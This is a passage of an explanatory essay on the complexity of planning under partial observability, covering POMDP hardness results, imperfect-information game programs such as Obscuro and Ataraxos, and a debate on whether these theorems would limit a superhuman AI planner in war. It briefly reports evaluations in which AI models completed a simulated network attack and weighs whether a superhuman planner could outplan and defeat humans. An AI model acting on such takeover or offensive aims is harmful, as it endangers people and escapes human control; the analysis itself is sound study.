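Observability makes planning easier without making the covering number small. With a sensor that shows nothing half the time, a long run of blank readings can lead the planner to exponentially many beliefs that are far apart. Such runs are very unlikely, so a method that only has to be accurate on average can ignore them. Hsu and colleagues' algorithm can't, because the covering number depends on every reachable belief, however improbable.

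### Why the algorithm can't be much faster

Golowich and colleagues also showed that no polynomial-time method exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that, in the worst case, deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be satisfied takes time exponential in n, even if each clause has only three variables. It is stronger than the conjecture that P and NP differ.

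The proof again hides a random clause from the planner, but now the sensor reports the whole state, including the clause, with probability γ. A planner that learns the clause can easily satisfy it, so the proof uses many repeated trials, each short enough that the planner sometimes learns nothing.

Suppose a formula has 200 variables and 1,000 clauses, and γ is 1/2. Each action sets ten variables, so a trial lasts 20 steps. In about one trial in a million, all 20 reports are random, and the planner can be sure of success only if its values satisfy every clause. If the formula can't be satisfied, the planner fails at least one in 1,000 of these trials on average, so over a billion trials it will more likely than not fail at least once. If the formula can be satisfied, the planner can use the same satisfying values every time and never fail. The planner is rewarded only if it never fails, so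 even a rough estimate of the best score is enough to tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

The size of this planning problem grows exponentially in √n rather than n, so a polynomial-time planner would decide the formula in time exponential in √n, which the hypothesis rules out. By the same argument, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to 1/γ, so the worst-case time rises steeply as the sensor gets worse.

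### Telling states apart is not enough

Requiring every pair of *beliefs* to lead to different observations is stricter than requiring this only of every pair of states. Suppose a sensor never beeps in state 1, beeps half the time in state 2 and always beeps in state 3. Any two states differ in how often it beeps. But a planner that is sure of state 2 and one that gives states 1 and 3 equal probability both expect a beep half the time, so γ is 0.

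Golowich and colleagues turned this gap into a hardness proof. Each clause of a formula gets two twin states, and the sensor shows a number that depends on the twin. With three clauses, the numbers could be these:

| Clause | One twin shows | The other twin shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Any two of the six states lead to clearly different readings. But if both twins are equally likely, all four numbers are equally likely whichever clause the process has picked, so the readings carry no information about the clause. The process must choose between the twins again at every step, a detail the published sketch omits, because otherwise a few readings would reveal the clause. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, near-optimal planning for such problems takes time exponential in some fixed power of their size.

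### Sensors with fewer readings than states

Observability can hold only if there are at least as many observations as states. With fewer, some pair of different beliefs leads to the same observations, as with the beeping sensor. Of the seven test problems on which Ye and colleagues compared solvers, only Laser Tag has enough observations. Observability must also hold at every step, whatever action the planner takes. In the tiger problem, listening has a γ of 0.7, but opening a door reveals nothing about where the tiger goes next, so the problem as a whole isn't observable.

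*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaced observability with a weaker condition. A decoder is a rule, possibly random, that guesses the state from the latest observation alone. A problem is ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ whatever the true state is. The beeping sensor has a ρ of 1/2 because the decoder guesses between states 1 and 2 with equal probability after silence, and between states 2 and 3 with equal probability after a beep.

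Their algorithm also runs in quasipolynomial time for any fixed ρ, but it doesn't need early errors to fade quickly. If each guess is right with probability 1/2, at least one of the last seven is right with probability above 0.99. If the planner could identify the latest correct guess, it could start from that state and update its belief from there. Because it can't, it keeps a probability for each possibility and uses this short list instead of the full history.

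Every observable problem is also decodable, with a ρ of at least a constant times γ², so the theorem covers the earlier one. It also covers a case that Burago and colleagues studied in 1996, in which each observation can come from only a few states. The new condition is also easier to check, because a computer can find the best ρ for a given sensor in polynomial time, whereas Dobson and colleagues proved that finding the best γ is NP-hard.

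Decodability is a matter of degree, since even a broken sensor has a ρ of 1/S, the success rate of a blind guess. The value of ρ also cannot exceed the number of observations divided by the number of states, because each observation can contribute at most one correct guess across all the states. In Tag, with 30 observations and 870 states, ρ is at most about 1/29. Neither condition therefore explains much about why solvers succeed on most of the standard test problems, where the planner usually has to combine many poor readings. In 2022, Golowich and colleagues asked whether a condition on several observations taken together could also guarantee fast planning.

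### When the planner must learn the model

All these results assume that the planner knows how the state changes. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) removed this assumption. Its algorithm learns a near-optimal policy by repeated trials, again in quasipolynomial time. Earlier methods for learning in POMDPs had mostly assumed that some other program would solve the hard planning problems.

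A learner has to explore every state it can reach, which is difficult if it never sees the state. The algorithm looks for a small set of policies whose observation probabilities can be combined to produce those of any other policy. In an observable problem, different beliefs lead to different observation probabilities, so the learner can use these policies to explore every reachable state without knowing which one it is in.

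### Better sensors, jamming and deception

Golowich and colleagues defend their condition partly on the practical grounds that the way a system changes is often fixed, but its owner can usually add sensors or buy better ones. Dobson and colleagues give the example of a baby, whose parents can't change how hunger develops but can measure how much milk the baby drinks. According to the theorems, a better sensor can both improve the policy and make a good policy easier to compute.

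An opponent can make planning harder by jamming the sensor. If a sensor shows the true state half the time and jamming blanks out half its readings, γ drops from 1/2 to 1/4. As the table shows, the planner then needs 19 steps of memory instead of 8. The work grows by a larger factor than the memory, because the number of windows grows exponentially with their length. In the general guarantee, halving γ multiplies the exponent of the running time by 16, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the exponent must at least double in the worst case.

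A deceived sensor can still be informative. Suppose a sensor reports which of two roads an enemy column is on, and the enemy can make it give the wrong answer. If the report is right with probability q, then γ = |2q − 1|. A sensor that is right 85% of the time has a γ of 0.7, and one that is right 65% of the time has a γ of 0.3. A sensor that is always wrong has a γ of 1, because the planner can reverse its reports. The enemy hides the column best by making true and false reports equally common, which reduces γ to 0 and makes the reports worthless. This assumes that the planner knows q. If the planner believes the sensor is usually right when it is usually wrong, the reports will mislead it even if γ is high.

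Worse sensors can never raise the best achievable score, but they don't always make the best policy harder to compute. When the sensors give no information, planning over a fixed number of steps is only NP-complete. In the worst case, exact planning is hardest when the sensors give some information about the state but not enough.

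## 1979–2026: hidden opponents, in theory and in play

In a POMDP, chance settles everything the planner doesn't choose, but in a card game or a war, some of it is up to an opponent who wants the planner to fail and has secrets too. *Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information* (Jones, 1977) gave early evidence that hidden information makes games harder to solve, using a simple game with one token on a graph. A computer can work out who wins in polynomial time if the players see the state of the game, but if they play blindfold, the problem needs polynomial space, and so probably far more time.

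### One opponent

Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, proved that deciding whether one player has a strategy that is certain to win is complete for doubly exponential time when each player can hide part of the position from the other. This result applies to games that are described compactly by variables and rules and can go on for any number of moves. An earlier paper, *Universal games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1979), also covered "blindfold" games, in which the player never sees anything the opponent changes. For these games, the same problem is complete for exponential space. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, give Battleship and Mastermind as examples of games of incomplete information.

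The table adds the classes for full sight, which come from Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, and a result about teams explained below:

| Who needs a guaranteed win | Complexity |
|---|---|
| one player with full sight and no opponent, as in a sliding-block puzzle | PSPACE |
| a player with full sight against an opponent, as in chess on a board of any size | EXP |
| a player who never sees what the opponent changes | EXPSPACE |
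| a player who sees part of what the opponent changes | 2-EXP |
| a team whose members see different things | undecidable |

The first four classes are the ones Rintanen lists for planning. When a plan must be certain to succeed, it makes no difference whether chance or an opponent picks the outcomes, so the results for contingent planning also cover a single opponent.

For the same reason, it doesn't matter how much the opponent knows. A guaranteed win has to work even against an ignorant opponent who makes lucky guesses. Reif and Peterson show that replacing all the opponents with one who sees everything doesn't change whether a guaranteed win exists.

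### Allies who see different things

Agents that have the same goal but can't share what they see face a harder planning problem than a single agent does. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two such agents is NEXP-complete when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states, while planning for a single agent with the same limit is PSPACE-complete. The two-agent result holds even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the whole state.

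A small puzzle shows where the extra difficulty comes from. Three rooms all adjoin one another, and each must be red or blue, with neighbours in different colours. This is impossible because there are only two colours for three rooms. An examiner picks a room at random twice, possibly the same one, and asks for the colour of each pick. A single planner who hears both questions can always answer acceptably by giving the same colour if the rooms are the same and different colours if they aren't. If two partners hear only one question each, both need an answer ready for every room, and no two lists of answers work for more than seven of the nine possible pairs of questions.

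Bernstein and colleagues' proof works the same way on a much larger scale. The agents must cover a square board with tiles, under rules about which types of tile may lie next to each other. A board of 1,024 by 1,024 has about a million squares, but its size can be written in a few digits. The process gives each agent the location of a random square, one binary digit at a time, and the agent then names the tile that goes there. If both agents get the same square, they must name the same tile. If their squares are neighbours, the rules must allow the two tiles to touch.

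As in Lusena and colleagues' proof, the process can't store everything, so it makes each agent repeat its location afterwards and secretly checks one digit. The exchange takes 44 steps for this board. The agents are certain to avoid a penalty only if they both answer from the same valid tiling of the entire board.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's algorithm for a single planner saves memory by choosing the best action after each history separately. With two agents, the right tile for one agent's square depends on what the partner would name for each neighbouring square, which depends in turn on what the first agent would name for the squares around those, and so on across the board. The answers for a million squares must all fit together, although any one run tests only two of them. Bernstein and colleagues prove their upper bound by guessing both agents' complete policies, which are exponentially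 long, and then checking them. Since NEXP is known to be larger than P, no fast method can solve all such problems, even if P equals PSPACE.

If the agents could tell each other everything immediately, they would act as a single planner. Partial communication helps less. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm for agents that share information every K steps, and the number of states it must consider grows doubly exponentially with K.

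### Three players and a finite board

Three players are enough to make a game undecidable if the number of moves has no limit. Gary Peterson and John Reif announced this in 1979 in *Multiple-person alternation*, which extended Reif's model of two-player games to teams. Two allies play against one opponent, and the proof requires the allies to recite the steps a computer program takes.

Each ally recites the full record of the program's run, one symbol at a time, without hearing the other. The opponent's memory is small and fixed, so it can't store a whole line of the record. But it can let one ally get exactly one line ahead of the other and compare the two recitals symbol by symbol, which exposes any wrong step. Neither ally knows how far the other has got, so any symbol might be the one being checked, and the only safe strategy is to recite the true record. The allies have a guaranteed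 win exactly when the program halts.

Rintanen's proof for conformant planning uses the same idea, but the planning problem has to store the position of one tape cell, which limits the tape to exponential length. In the team game, the second ally's recital replaces this stored position, so the tape can grow without limit.

Demaine and Hearn found two mistakes in the original argument. The game for which Peterson and Reif claimed the result is decidable with two allies and one opponent. The proof also fails if the players take turns in a fixed order, because an ally can then count turns. The ally who is behind knows that nobody can check its recitation, so it can recite nonsense. Demaine and Hearn repaired the proof by giving each ally two separate records to recite. On every turn the opponent secretly tells each ally which of its two records to continue, so neither ally can work out which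 lines are being compared.

A game can be undecidable even on a finite board, where positions must eventually repeat. Demaine and Hearn explain that the players don't know when a position has repeated, so to play well they have to remember the entire history of the game, which keeps growing.

The problem becomes decidable again if the allies can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. A headquarters that instantly saw everything its units saw would fit this condition, but two patrols that each see something the other can't would not. Reif and Peterson gave an algorithm for the ordered case. Its running time rises by one more exponential for each group of allies with a different view, and *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* proves that this increase is unavoidable in the worst case.

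### Two teams

In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent has its own observations and its own rewards, so agents can compete as well as cooperate. In 2008, Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether one of two opposing teams has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Allen, 2015) explains that this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems an NEXP machine could solve if it could also get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

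The proof again uses tilings. The first team needs a valid tiling whose bottom row is not the top row of any valid tiling. The second team can ruin the first team's reward by answering from a valid tiling with that row at the top. The proof needs at least two agents on each team, because a single agent who heard all the questions could fake a tiling, as in the puzzle with the three rooms. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open whether the problem is easier when one or both teams have only one agent.

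Their second team may sacrifice its own reward to harm the first, which is arguably unrealistic. Allen therefore counted only opposing policies that also give the second team a positive expected reward. The problem is still NEXP^NP-complete, and in this version the teams can be of any size.

### Random play and the size of the game tree

Requiring a certain win ignores the benefit of being unpredictable. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes an endgame in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. White gives up a rook and can then attack the black king with a bishop from either of two squares. If White chooses between them with equal probability, the attack wins immediately at least half the time, even against a perfect opponent. By Reif's standard, the same attack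 has no value because Black might guess correctly.

If two players' interests are exactly opposed and neither forgets anything, a computer can find optimal random strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, which contains every possible course of the game. For each sequence of a player's own actions, the computer uses one number, the probability that the player would make all those choices if the game allowed it. The expected result is linear in each player's numbers, so the computer can use linear programming, a standard fast method. With two allies who see different things, the result depends on the product of their probabilities, and the method no longer works.

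The difficulty is the size of the game tree. The rules of chess encode the game compactly, on a single page, but an explicit encoding lists the whole tree. Zhang and Sandholm's program played games that lasted 117 turns on average, counting both sides. Even with only ten choices per turn, a tree that deep would have more than 10¹¹⁶ branches.

When both players see everything, a program can search forward from the current position and ignore most of the game tree. With hidden information, the value of a position also depends on how the players would have acted in other situations. A large bet in poker is worth more if the opponent believes it shows a strong hand, and that belief depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with a weak one. A program therefore has to consider situations that either player might think possible, including ones it knows did not occur.

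### Poker, 2017–2019

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player holds two hidden cards, so there are 1,326 possible hands and about 1.6 million pairs of hands, few enough for a computer to consider them all. Programs called DeepStack and Libratus did so by solving the rest of the game afresh during play, and they reached the level of top professionals or beat them. In 2019 Pluribus did the same in games with more than two players, using shortcuts specific to poker. These methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, and for several years nobody could apply them to much larger games.

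### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, a player wins by capturing the opponent's king and gets no warning when their own king is under attack. Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, has to consider about 17,000 possible positions on an average turn, though the number often reaches a million and can reach a billion. A poker-style search would also have to include the positions the opponent might think possible, the positions the opponent might think the player considers possible, and so on, which can total 10¹⁸. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each reached after only two moves by each side, that are nine steps of this reasoning apart.

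Obscuro stores every position consistent with its observations. On each turn it draws a few hundred of them at random and builds a tree of possible continuations. It computes strategies for both sides that are close to optimal within that tree, extends the tree where those strategies lead, and repeats this until its time runs out. To keep the tree small, it drops any position that it knows the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled out. It estimates the value of a position with Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess. In its matches against people, Obscuro ran on one desktop computer.

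Obscuro won 834 of 1,000 games against the best earlier program and drew 33. Against people with a wide range of ratings, it won 97 of 100 completed games and lost three. Zhang and Sandholm then invited the top-ranked player on the largest site for the game to a 20-game match over two days, which left a night to study the first ten games. Obscuro won 16 and lost four. This is strong evidence that Obscuro is the better player, but 20 games are too few to tell by how much, since the result is compatible with a true winning rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

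Obscuro bluffs. In one game it captured a piece with an undefended bishop, because the opponent couldn't rule out that a queen was protecting the bishop. In another game, when it was losing to the top-ranked player, it left its own king exposed, sent its queen on a long detour out of sight, and captured its opponent's king. A player who saw the queen coming could have stopped the attack easily. Yet the program plays better when it limits its randomness. When it chose at random among at most three moves, and only when this seemed safe, it scored 70% against a version without that limit.

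The program still plays under uncertainty. Zhang and Sandholm report that most games, including most of those against the top-ranked player, were decided when one side lost a piece to something it couldn't see. They argue that strong players take such risks deliberately and are better at choosing which ones to take.

Obscuro has several known limits:

- Dropping positions from the tree can remove ones that matter, so its search has no general guarantee of finding the best strategy.
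- It needs a good way to value positions, which ordinary chess happened to supply. With a crude substitute, it still narrowly beat the earlier program but scored only 18% against the full version.
- It must hold every possible position in memory, which is out of the question for games with much more hidden information.
- It doesn't study its opponent, so it may take risks against a weak player that it could avoid.

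More thinking time helps, but with diminishing returns. A version given 1/8 of a second per move scored 56% against the same program given 1/16 of a second, while a version given 16 seconds scored 52% against one given 8 seconds.

### Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type becomes known only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so no program can list them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ game states.

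DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon in 2022, and the survey reports that it ranked third there. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) give this result less weight because most strong players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

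Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, learned by playing against itself. This is difficult when information is hidden, because learning tends to go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that faces too much rock switches to paper, its copy switches to scissors, and neither improves. At first, Sokota and colleagues kept the program's play close to random but allowed large changes to its strategy. As training went on, they let its play become less random and made the changes smaller.

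A second network was trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move in a match, Ataraxos uses it to generate likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out the candidate moves for up to 40 turns, and shifts its choice towards the moves that did well. This takes a little over a second per move.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more titles than any other player. He knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He also earned extra money for every win and draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. At that year's world championship, it won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

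Guessing the hidden pieces well mattered less than one might expect. On the rating scale Sokota and colleagues used, the trained network scored 2095 without search and 2218 with it. The rating was still 2148 when the search used guesses made without considering how a sensible opponent would play. Most of the program's strength therefore came from habits of play that work against many possible arrangements. Search lowered the rating to 1733 when nothing kept it close to the trained network's choices, because the program exploited quirks in its simulated opponent that other opponents didn't share.

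This search can improve play only so much, because it makes just one improvement to the trained strategy per move, however much time it has. Nobody has shown how far Ataraxos is from optimal play. It has beaten the best human players, but they may be far from optimal themselves.

The same techniques also work for allies with separate observations. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can exchange only limited hints. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this type of problem is NEXP-complete. Three copies of the program averaged 24.86 points out of 25, which is at most 0.14 below the optimum. The copies had trained together, which amounts to agreeing on a complete joint policy in advance.

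### Later results

A more recent program plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which both sides move in real time and see only part of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it for a week on four graphics processors, with only wins and losses as feedback. It finished first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. The table gives its results against the two strongest human players alongside the other matches:

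| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog of War chess | best earlier program | 834 | 33 | 133 |
| Fog of War chess | players rated 1450 to 2006 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Fog of War chess | top-ranked player | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Stratego | visitors at the world championship | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Stratego with eight pieces a side | Pim Niemeijer | 31 | 5 | 14 |
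| Generals.io | one of the two strongest players | 189 | – | 67 |
| Generals.io | the other | 32 | – | 18 |

The margins are smaller in the eight-piece version of Stratego, although less information is hidden. Sokota and colleagues describe it as a more precarious game, in which good play involves more risk and the outcome of a single game depends more on luck.

AI systems have also acted under partial observability outside games. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in April and May 2026, models completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, the success rate per step would be about 96% in the first case and 98% in the second. With only ten attempts each time, chance could explain much of the rise.

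### Rules, simulation and repetition

The game programs benefited from fixed rules, cheap simulation and repeated play, and a real conflict offers much less of each.

Because the rules are fixed, Obscuro's list is certain to include the true position. Ataraxos plays against a known set of 40 pieces with known abilities. In a war, the enemy may have a weapon, an ally or an aim that the planner never thought to include, and searching the list for longer won't add it. Also, in these two games one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas two countries at war may both prefer some settlement to fighting on.

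Ataraxos trained on 163 million simulated games for less than $8,000. People would need about 9,300 years to play that many games one after another, at half an hour each. Armed forces run simulations too, but someone first has to decide how the simulated enemy behaves. A planner trained against a wrong guess can learn to exploit the mistake, much as Ataraxos's unrestrained search exploited quirks in its own simulated opponent. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Computer networks come closer to meeting this condition than battlefields do, because software follows fixed rules and is easy to copy, but a copy is useful only to the extent that it matches the real network.

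Over many games, a player can measure how well a strategy works and benefit from its average result. An attack that wins half the time is excellent for a player who was losing anyway and has 19 more games to play. A government fights a particular war once, so it can't average out its losses, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether its strategy was good.

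## 2011–2026: the dispute over whether the theorems limit any planner, however intelligent

Programs now beat the best human players at Stratego and Fog of War chess, although games with hidden information are among the hardest problems in complexity theory. People disagree about what this implies for a planner far more intelligent than any human. Some expect it to face the same limits as everyone else, so that it would handle the uncertainty of war only slightly better than a good general. Others think complexity theory has almost no bearing on what such a planner could do.

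Most of the writing on both sides is about powerful AI in general, and little of it mentions planning with a hidden state. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* comes closest, because the argument it disputes includes "solving POMDPs" in a list of hard tasks.

### Why cleverness is no escape

A hardness theorem covers every algorithm, including those nobody has invented. A planning program designed by a superhuman AI would still be an algorithm, and so would one that kept rewriting itself. Theorists have proved that no algorithm can solve every conformant planning problem in polynomial time, so neither of these programs could.

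The theorems limit quantum computers too. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites a theorem by Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani that every problem a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE. Conformant and contingent planning are complete for provably larger classes, so a quantum computer can't solve all of those problems efficiently. Planning over a fixed number of steps with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete, so a quantum computer could solve it efficiently only if it could solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently. That would greatly surprise theorists, who don't believe that quantum computers can efficiently solve even NP-complete problems. Undecidable problems also stay undecidable, because an ordinary computer, given enough time, can compute anything a quantum computer can.

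Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people can use insight to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. If they could, they could also find the prime factors of enormous numbers, but computers do this better than people.

Gwern quotes two writers who base forecasts on this kind of reasoning. Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of interesting real-world problems grows much faster than their size, so each gain in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last. Nathan Myhrvold expects that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, which leaves work for people.

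### Which theorem would apply to a war

Some very general limits on knowledge are irrelevant here, because undecidability requires something unbounded and wars end. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) bases one of its two limits on intelligence on Gödel's theorem that no consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can settle every question. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a machine that Cris Moore designed on paper in 1990, a sort of pinball table with one moving part, whose behaviour is undecidable. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, rightly told the magazine that such limits are "inviolable".

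The doubly exponential result for contingent planning assumes that the plan must be certain to succeed, which few military commanders could insist on. If a commander instead wants the best chance of success, the war has a compact description, and the number of decisions is moderate, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Mundhenk and colleagues found the same class for planners that see everything, so partial observability doesn't raise the complexity class in this setting. Any argument from this result that a commander with limited information can't plan well would apply equally to a commander who sees everything.

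The case for a limit is stronger for an army than for a single planner, because Bernstein and colleagues' hardness result for agents that can't share what they see doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. A superhuman planner with good communications could avoid that extra difficulty as long as the enemy didn't cut them.

### What a million times more computing power buys

If planning time doubles with each yes-or-no variable in the description, a planner with a million times the computing power can handle about 20 more variables in the same time, because a million is about 2²⁰. If planning time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, going from 5 variables to 6 multiplies it by 2³², or about 4.3 billion, so a million times the power is not enough to add even that one variable.

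The table compares several rates of growth:

| Cost for n variables | Variables a planner can handle | With a million times the power |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| n to the power log₂ n | 1,000 | about 1,900 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 1,000 | about 1,145 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,000 | about 1,020 |
| 2 to the power 2ⁿ | 5 | 5 |

Looking further ahead takes just as much computation. A planner that goes through every sequence of actions and observations in the tiger problem must do six times as much work for each further step, so a million times the computing power lets it look only seven steps further. In a problem with ten actions and ten observations, the same increase adds three steps.

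A quantum computer helps more than this, but not by much in the last row. Aaronson describes Grover's algorithm, which searches 2ᴺ possibilities in about 2^(N/2) steps. Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can do better unless the possibilities have some structure it can use. If an ordinary computer can search all the settings of 40 variables, a quantum computer of the same speed could search all the settings of 80. But in a plain search through 2 to the power 2ⁿ possibilities, reducing the number of steps to its square root lets the computer handle exactly one more variable.

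These figures describe particular rates of growth, which the theorems don't establish. A proof that a problem is PSPACE-complete leaves open whether the worst-case running time grows like 2ⁿ or like the much slower-growing function in the second row. Growth rates can also be misleading at practical sizes. Aaronson mentions an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which counts as exponential even though the function is only about 1.01 for a million variables, and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which counts as efficient even though the number of steps has 3,011 digits for just two variables. Such cases are rare, and polynomial methods have usually been the usable ones in practice.

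Gwern objects that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed, when a powerful agent could acquire more of it or use it better. Faster hardware and careful programming might let one agent handle problems twice or ten times as large as another's. That is plausible when running time grows like n³, where n is the number of variables. When it grows like 2ⁿ, a millionfold gain adds only about 20 variables, which doubles the size of a problem only if it had about 20 to begin with. A superhuman planner with a large advantage would have to get most of it from something other than extra computing power.

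### Hard classes and ordinary instances

Gwern's better objection is that the problems people need to solve may not be the hardest ones. In a 2012 paper that the essay quotes, Rintanen reported that his planner had solved a test problem called Airport with 14,770 state variables and 13,840 actions. This was classical planning, which is PSPACE-complete, and the number of conceivable states has 4,447 digits. If the running time had doubled with each variable, no computer could have solved a version with a hundredth as many variables.

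Approximation also helps. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is NP-hard. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

Neither example applies neatly to the fog of war, because the planner sees the full state in Airport, and the travelling salesman problem is easier in the worst case than planning with a hidden state. No polynomial-time method can guarantee near-optimal plans for every POMDP unless P equals PSPACE, although solvers such as DESPOT often find good plans without such a guarantee.

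Part of being more intelligent might be noticing which problems are easy. Aaronson's example is the puzzle of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Anyone who counts sees at once that this is impossible. Standard satisfiability programs, given the puzzle as a logical formula, try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms can do no better, because those algorithms can't count the pigeons.

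A superhuman planner might find similar patterns in many military problems that human staffs and present programs still try to solve by testing arrangements. The theorems imply only that it too would fail on some instances. Nobody knows how many problems in a real war contain such patterns, and this uncertainty seems to me a bigger gap in the argument for a limit than any doubt about the theorems.

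*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern and claims that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer about the limits of AI or of people. A commenter in the online discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* disagrees, arguing that a problem's complexity is decent evidence of how hard it will be in practice, especially if the result concerns approximate answers to average instances. The argument for a limit needs a theorem of that kind, but the hardness theorems for POMDPs are about worst cases. An average-case version would require a probability distribution over wars, and there is no obvious way to obtain one.

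### An enemy who looks for the worst case

An enemy might deliberately choose hard instances, whereas those that arise naturally aren't selected for difficulty. Gwern mentions the example of quicksort, a popular sorting method that is usually faster than merge sort but much slower in the worst case. An attacker who can choose the lists to be sorted can therefore severely slow a system that uses quicksort.

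Encryption is a more serious example. Multiplying two large numbers is easy, but the fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps. Most encryption on the Internet relies on this difference, according to Aaronson. A quantum algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994 would make factoring fast, but only on a large enough quantum computer. Until one exists, one side in a war can set the other a problem that is hard nearly every time, as far as anyone knows. This is the best practical evidence that computational hardness can protect a secret from a cleverer opponent.

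Gwern answers with the example of the US National Security Agency, whose methods Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. The agency intercepted computers in the mail and planted hardware in them, tapped cables, stole keys and exploited faults in common software. It often did not need to solve the hard mathematical problem behind a cipher, because it could get the secret another way.

It is also unclear whether an army could make its opponent's *planning* problem hard the way a cipher makes a message hard to read. Cryptographers can produce hard instances whenever they like, but a general has to work with the available roads, fuel and troops, and needs a plan simple enough for the army's own officers to carry out.

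### The same theorems for human opponents

If a superhuman planner can't find the best plan, neither can a human general staff. Both sides then have to rely on heuristics, and the outcome depends on whose are better. Gwern quotes Aaronson making this point about P and NP, that robots wouldn't need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better heuristics than ours. Hardness theorems compare a planner with a perfect one, so they can't show how much better one imperfect planner is than another.

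A small advantage can be enough to win. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo's 2016 rating with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. The ratings imply that Komodo would have an expected score of about 94% in a single game and about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

Even a much smaller advantage adds up over many engagements. A side that wins 55% of its engagements has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101, and more than a 99.9% chance of winning the majority of 1,001. This assumes that the results are independent, which is doubtful in a war. A planner that is wrong about the enemy's reserves may lose many engagements for the same reason, and one early disaster can prevent the rest.

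Defenders of a limit can also reply that returns to intelligence diminish, so the edge may be tiny. Gwern agrees that returns diminish but disputes the conclusion by comparing animals. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but is not 11 times better at anything obvious. Humans have about 113 times as many as a cat, again with diminishing returns, yet they have taken over the planet. Neuron count is a crude measure, and the comparison is weak evidence about planning in particular, but it does show that diminishing returns on single tasks are compatible with enormous differences in outcome.

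### What no amount of computing can reveal

If a fair coin is hidden under a cup, a planner with unlimited computing power will guess which side is up correctly half the time, the same as a child. This limit comes from missing information, not computational complexity. The planning theorems concern how much computation a planner needs to make the best use of the information it has.

Aaronson illustrates the difference with a test. A king, Arthur, has two networks of about 10,000 points each. He secretly picks one, shuffles the labels on its points, and shows the result to Merlin, a wizard with unlimited computing power. Merlin has to say which network Arthur picked.

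If the two networks have different structures, Merlin can compute which one the shuffled copy came from. The crudest method is to try every relabelling, and the number of possibilities has 35,660 digits, but practical programs usually solve such problems easily. If the networks are the same apart from their labels, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so Merlin can only guess, and his chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. He could improve those odds by spying on Arthur, but not by thinking harder.

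Military codes show the same contrast. Anyone with enough computing power can recover a message encrypted by a method based on factoring, but no amount of computing can recover one encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and never reused, because every text of that length fits the encrypted message equally well.

Two of the small test problems separate the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by failures of computation. In the tiger problem, even a perfect planner earns about 6 points less per round than one that sees the tiger, so greater intelligence can't recover any of those points. POMCP's shortfall on the dark bridge came entirely from its computation, and a better planner recovers all of it. How much a superhuman planner would gain in a war depends on how much of a human commander's loss is of each kind.

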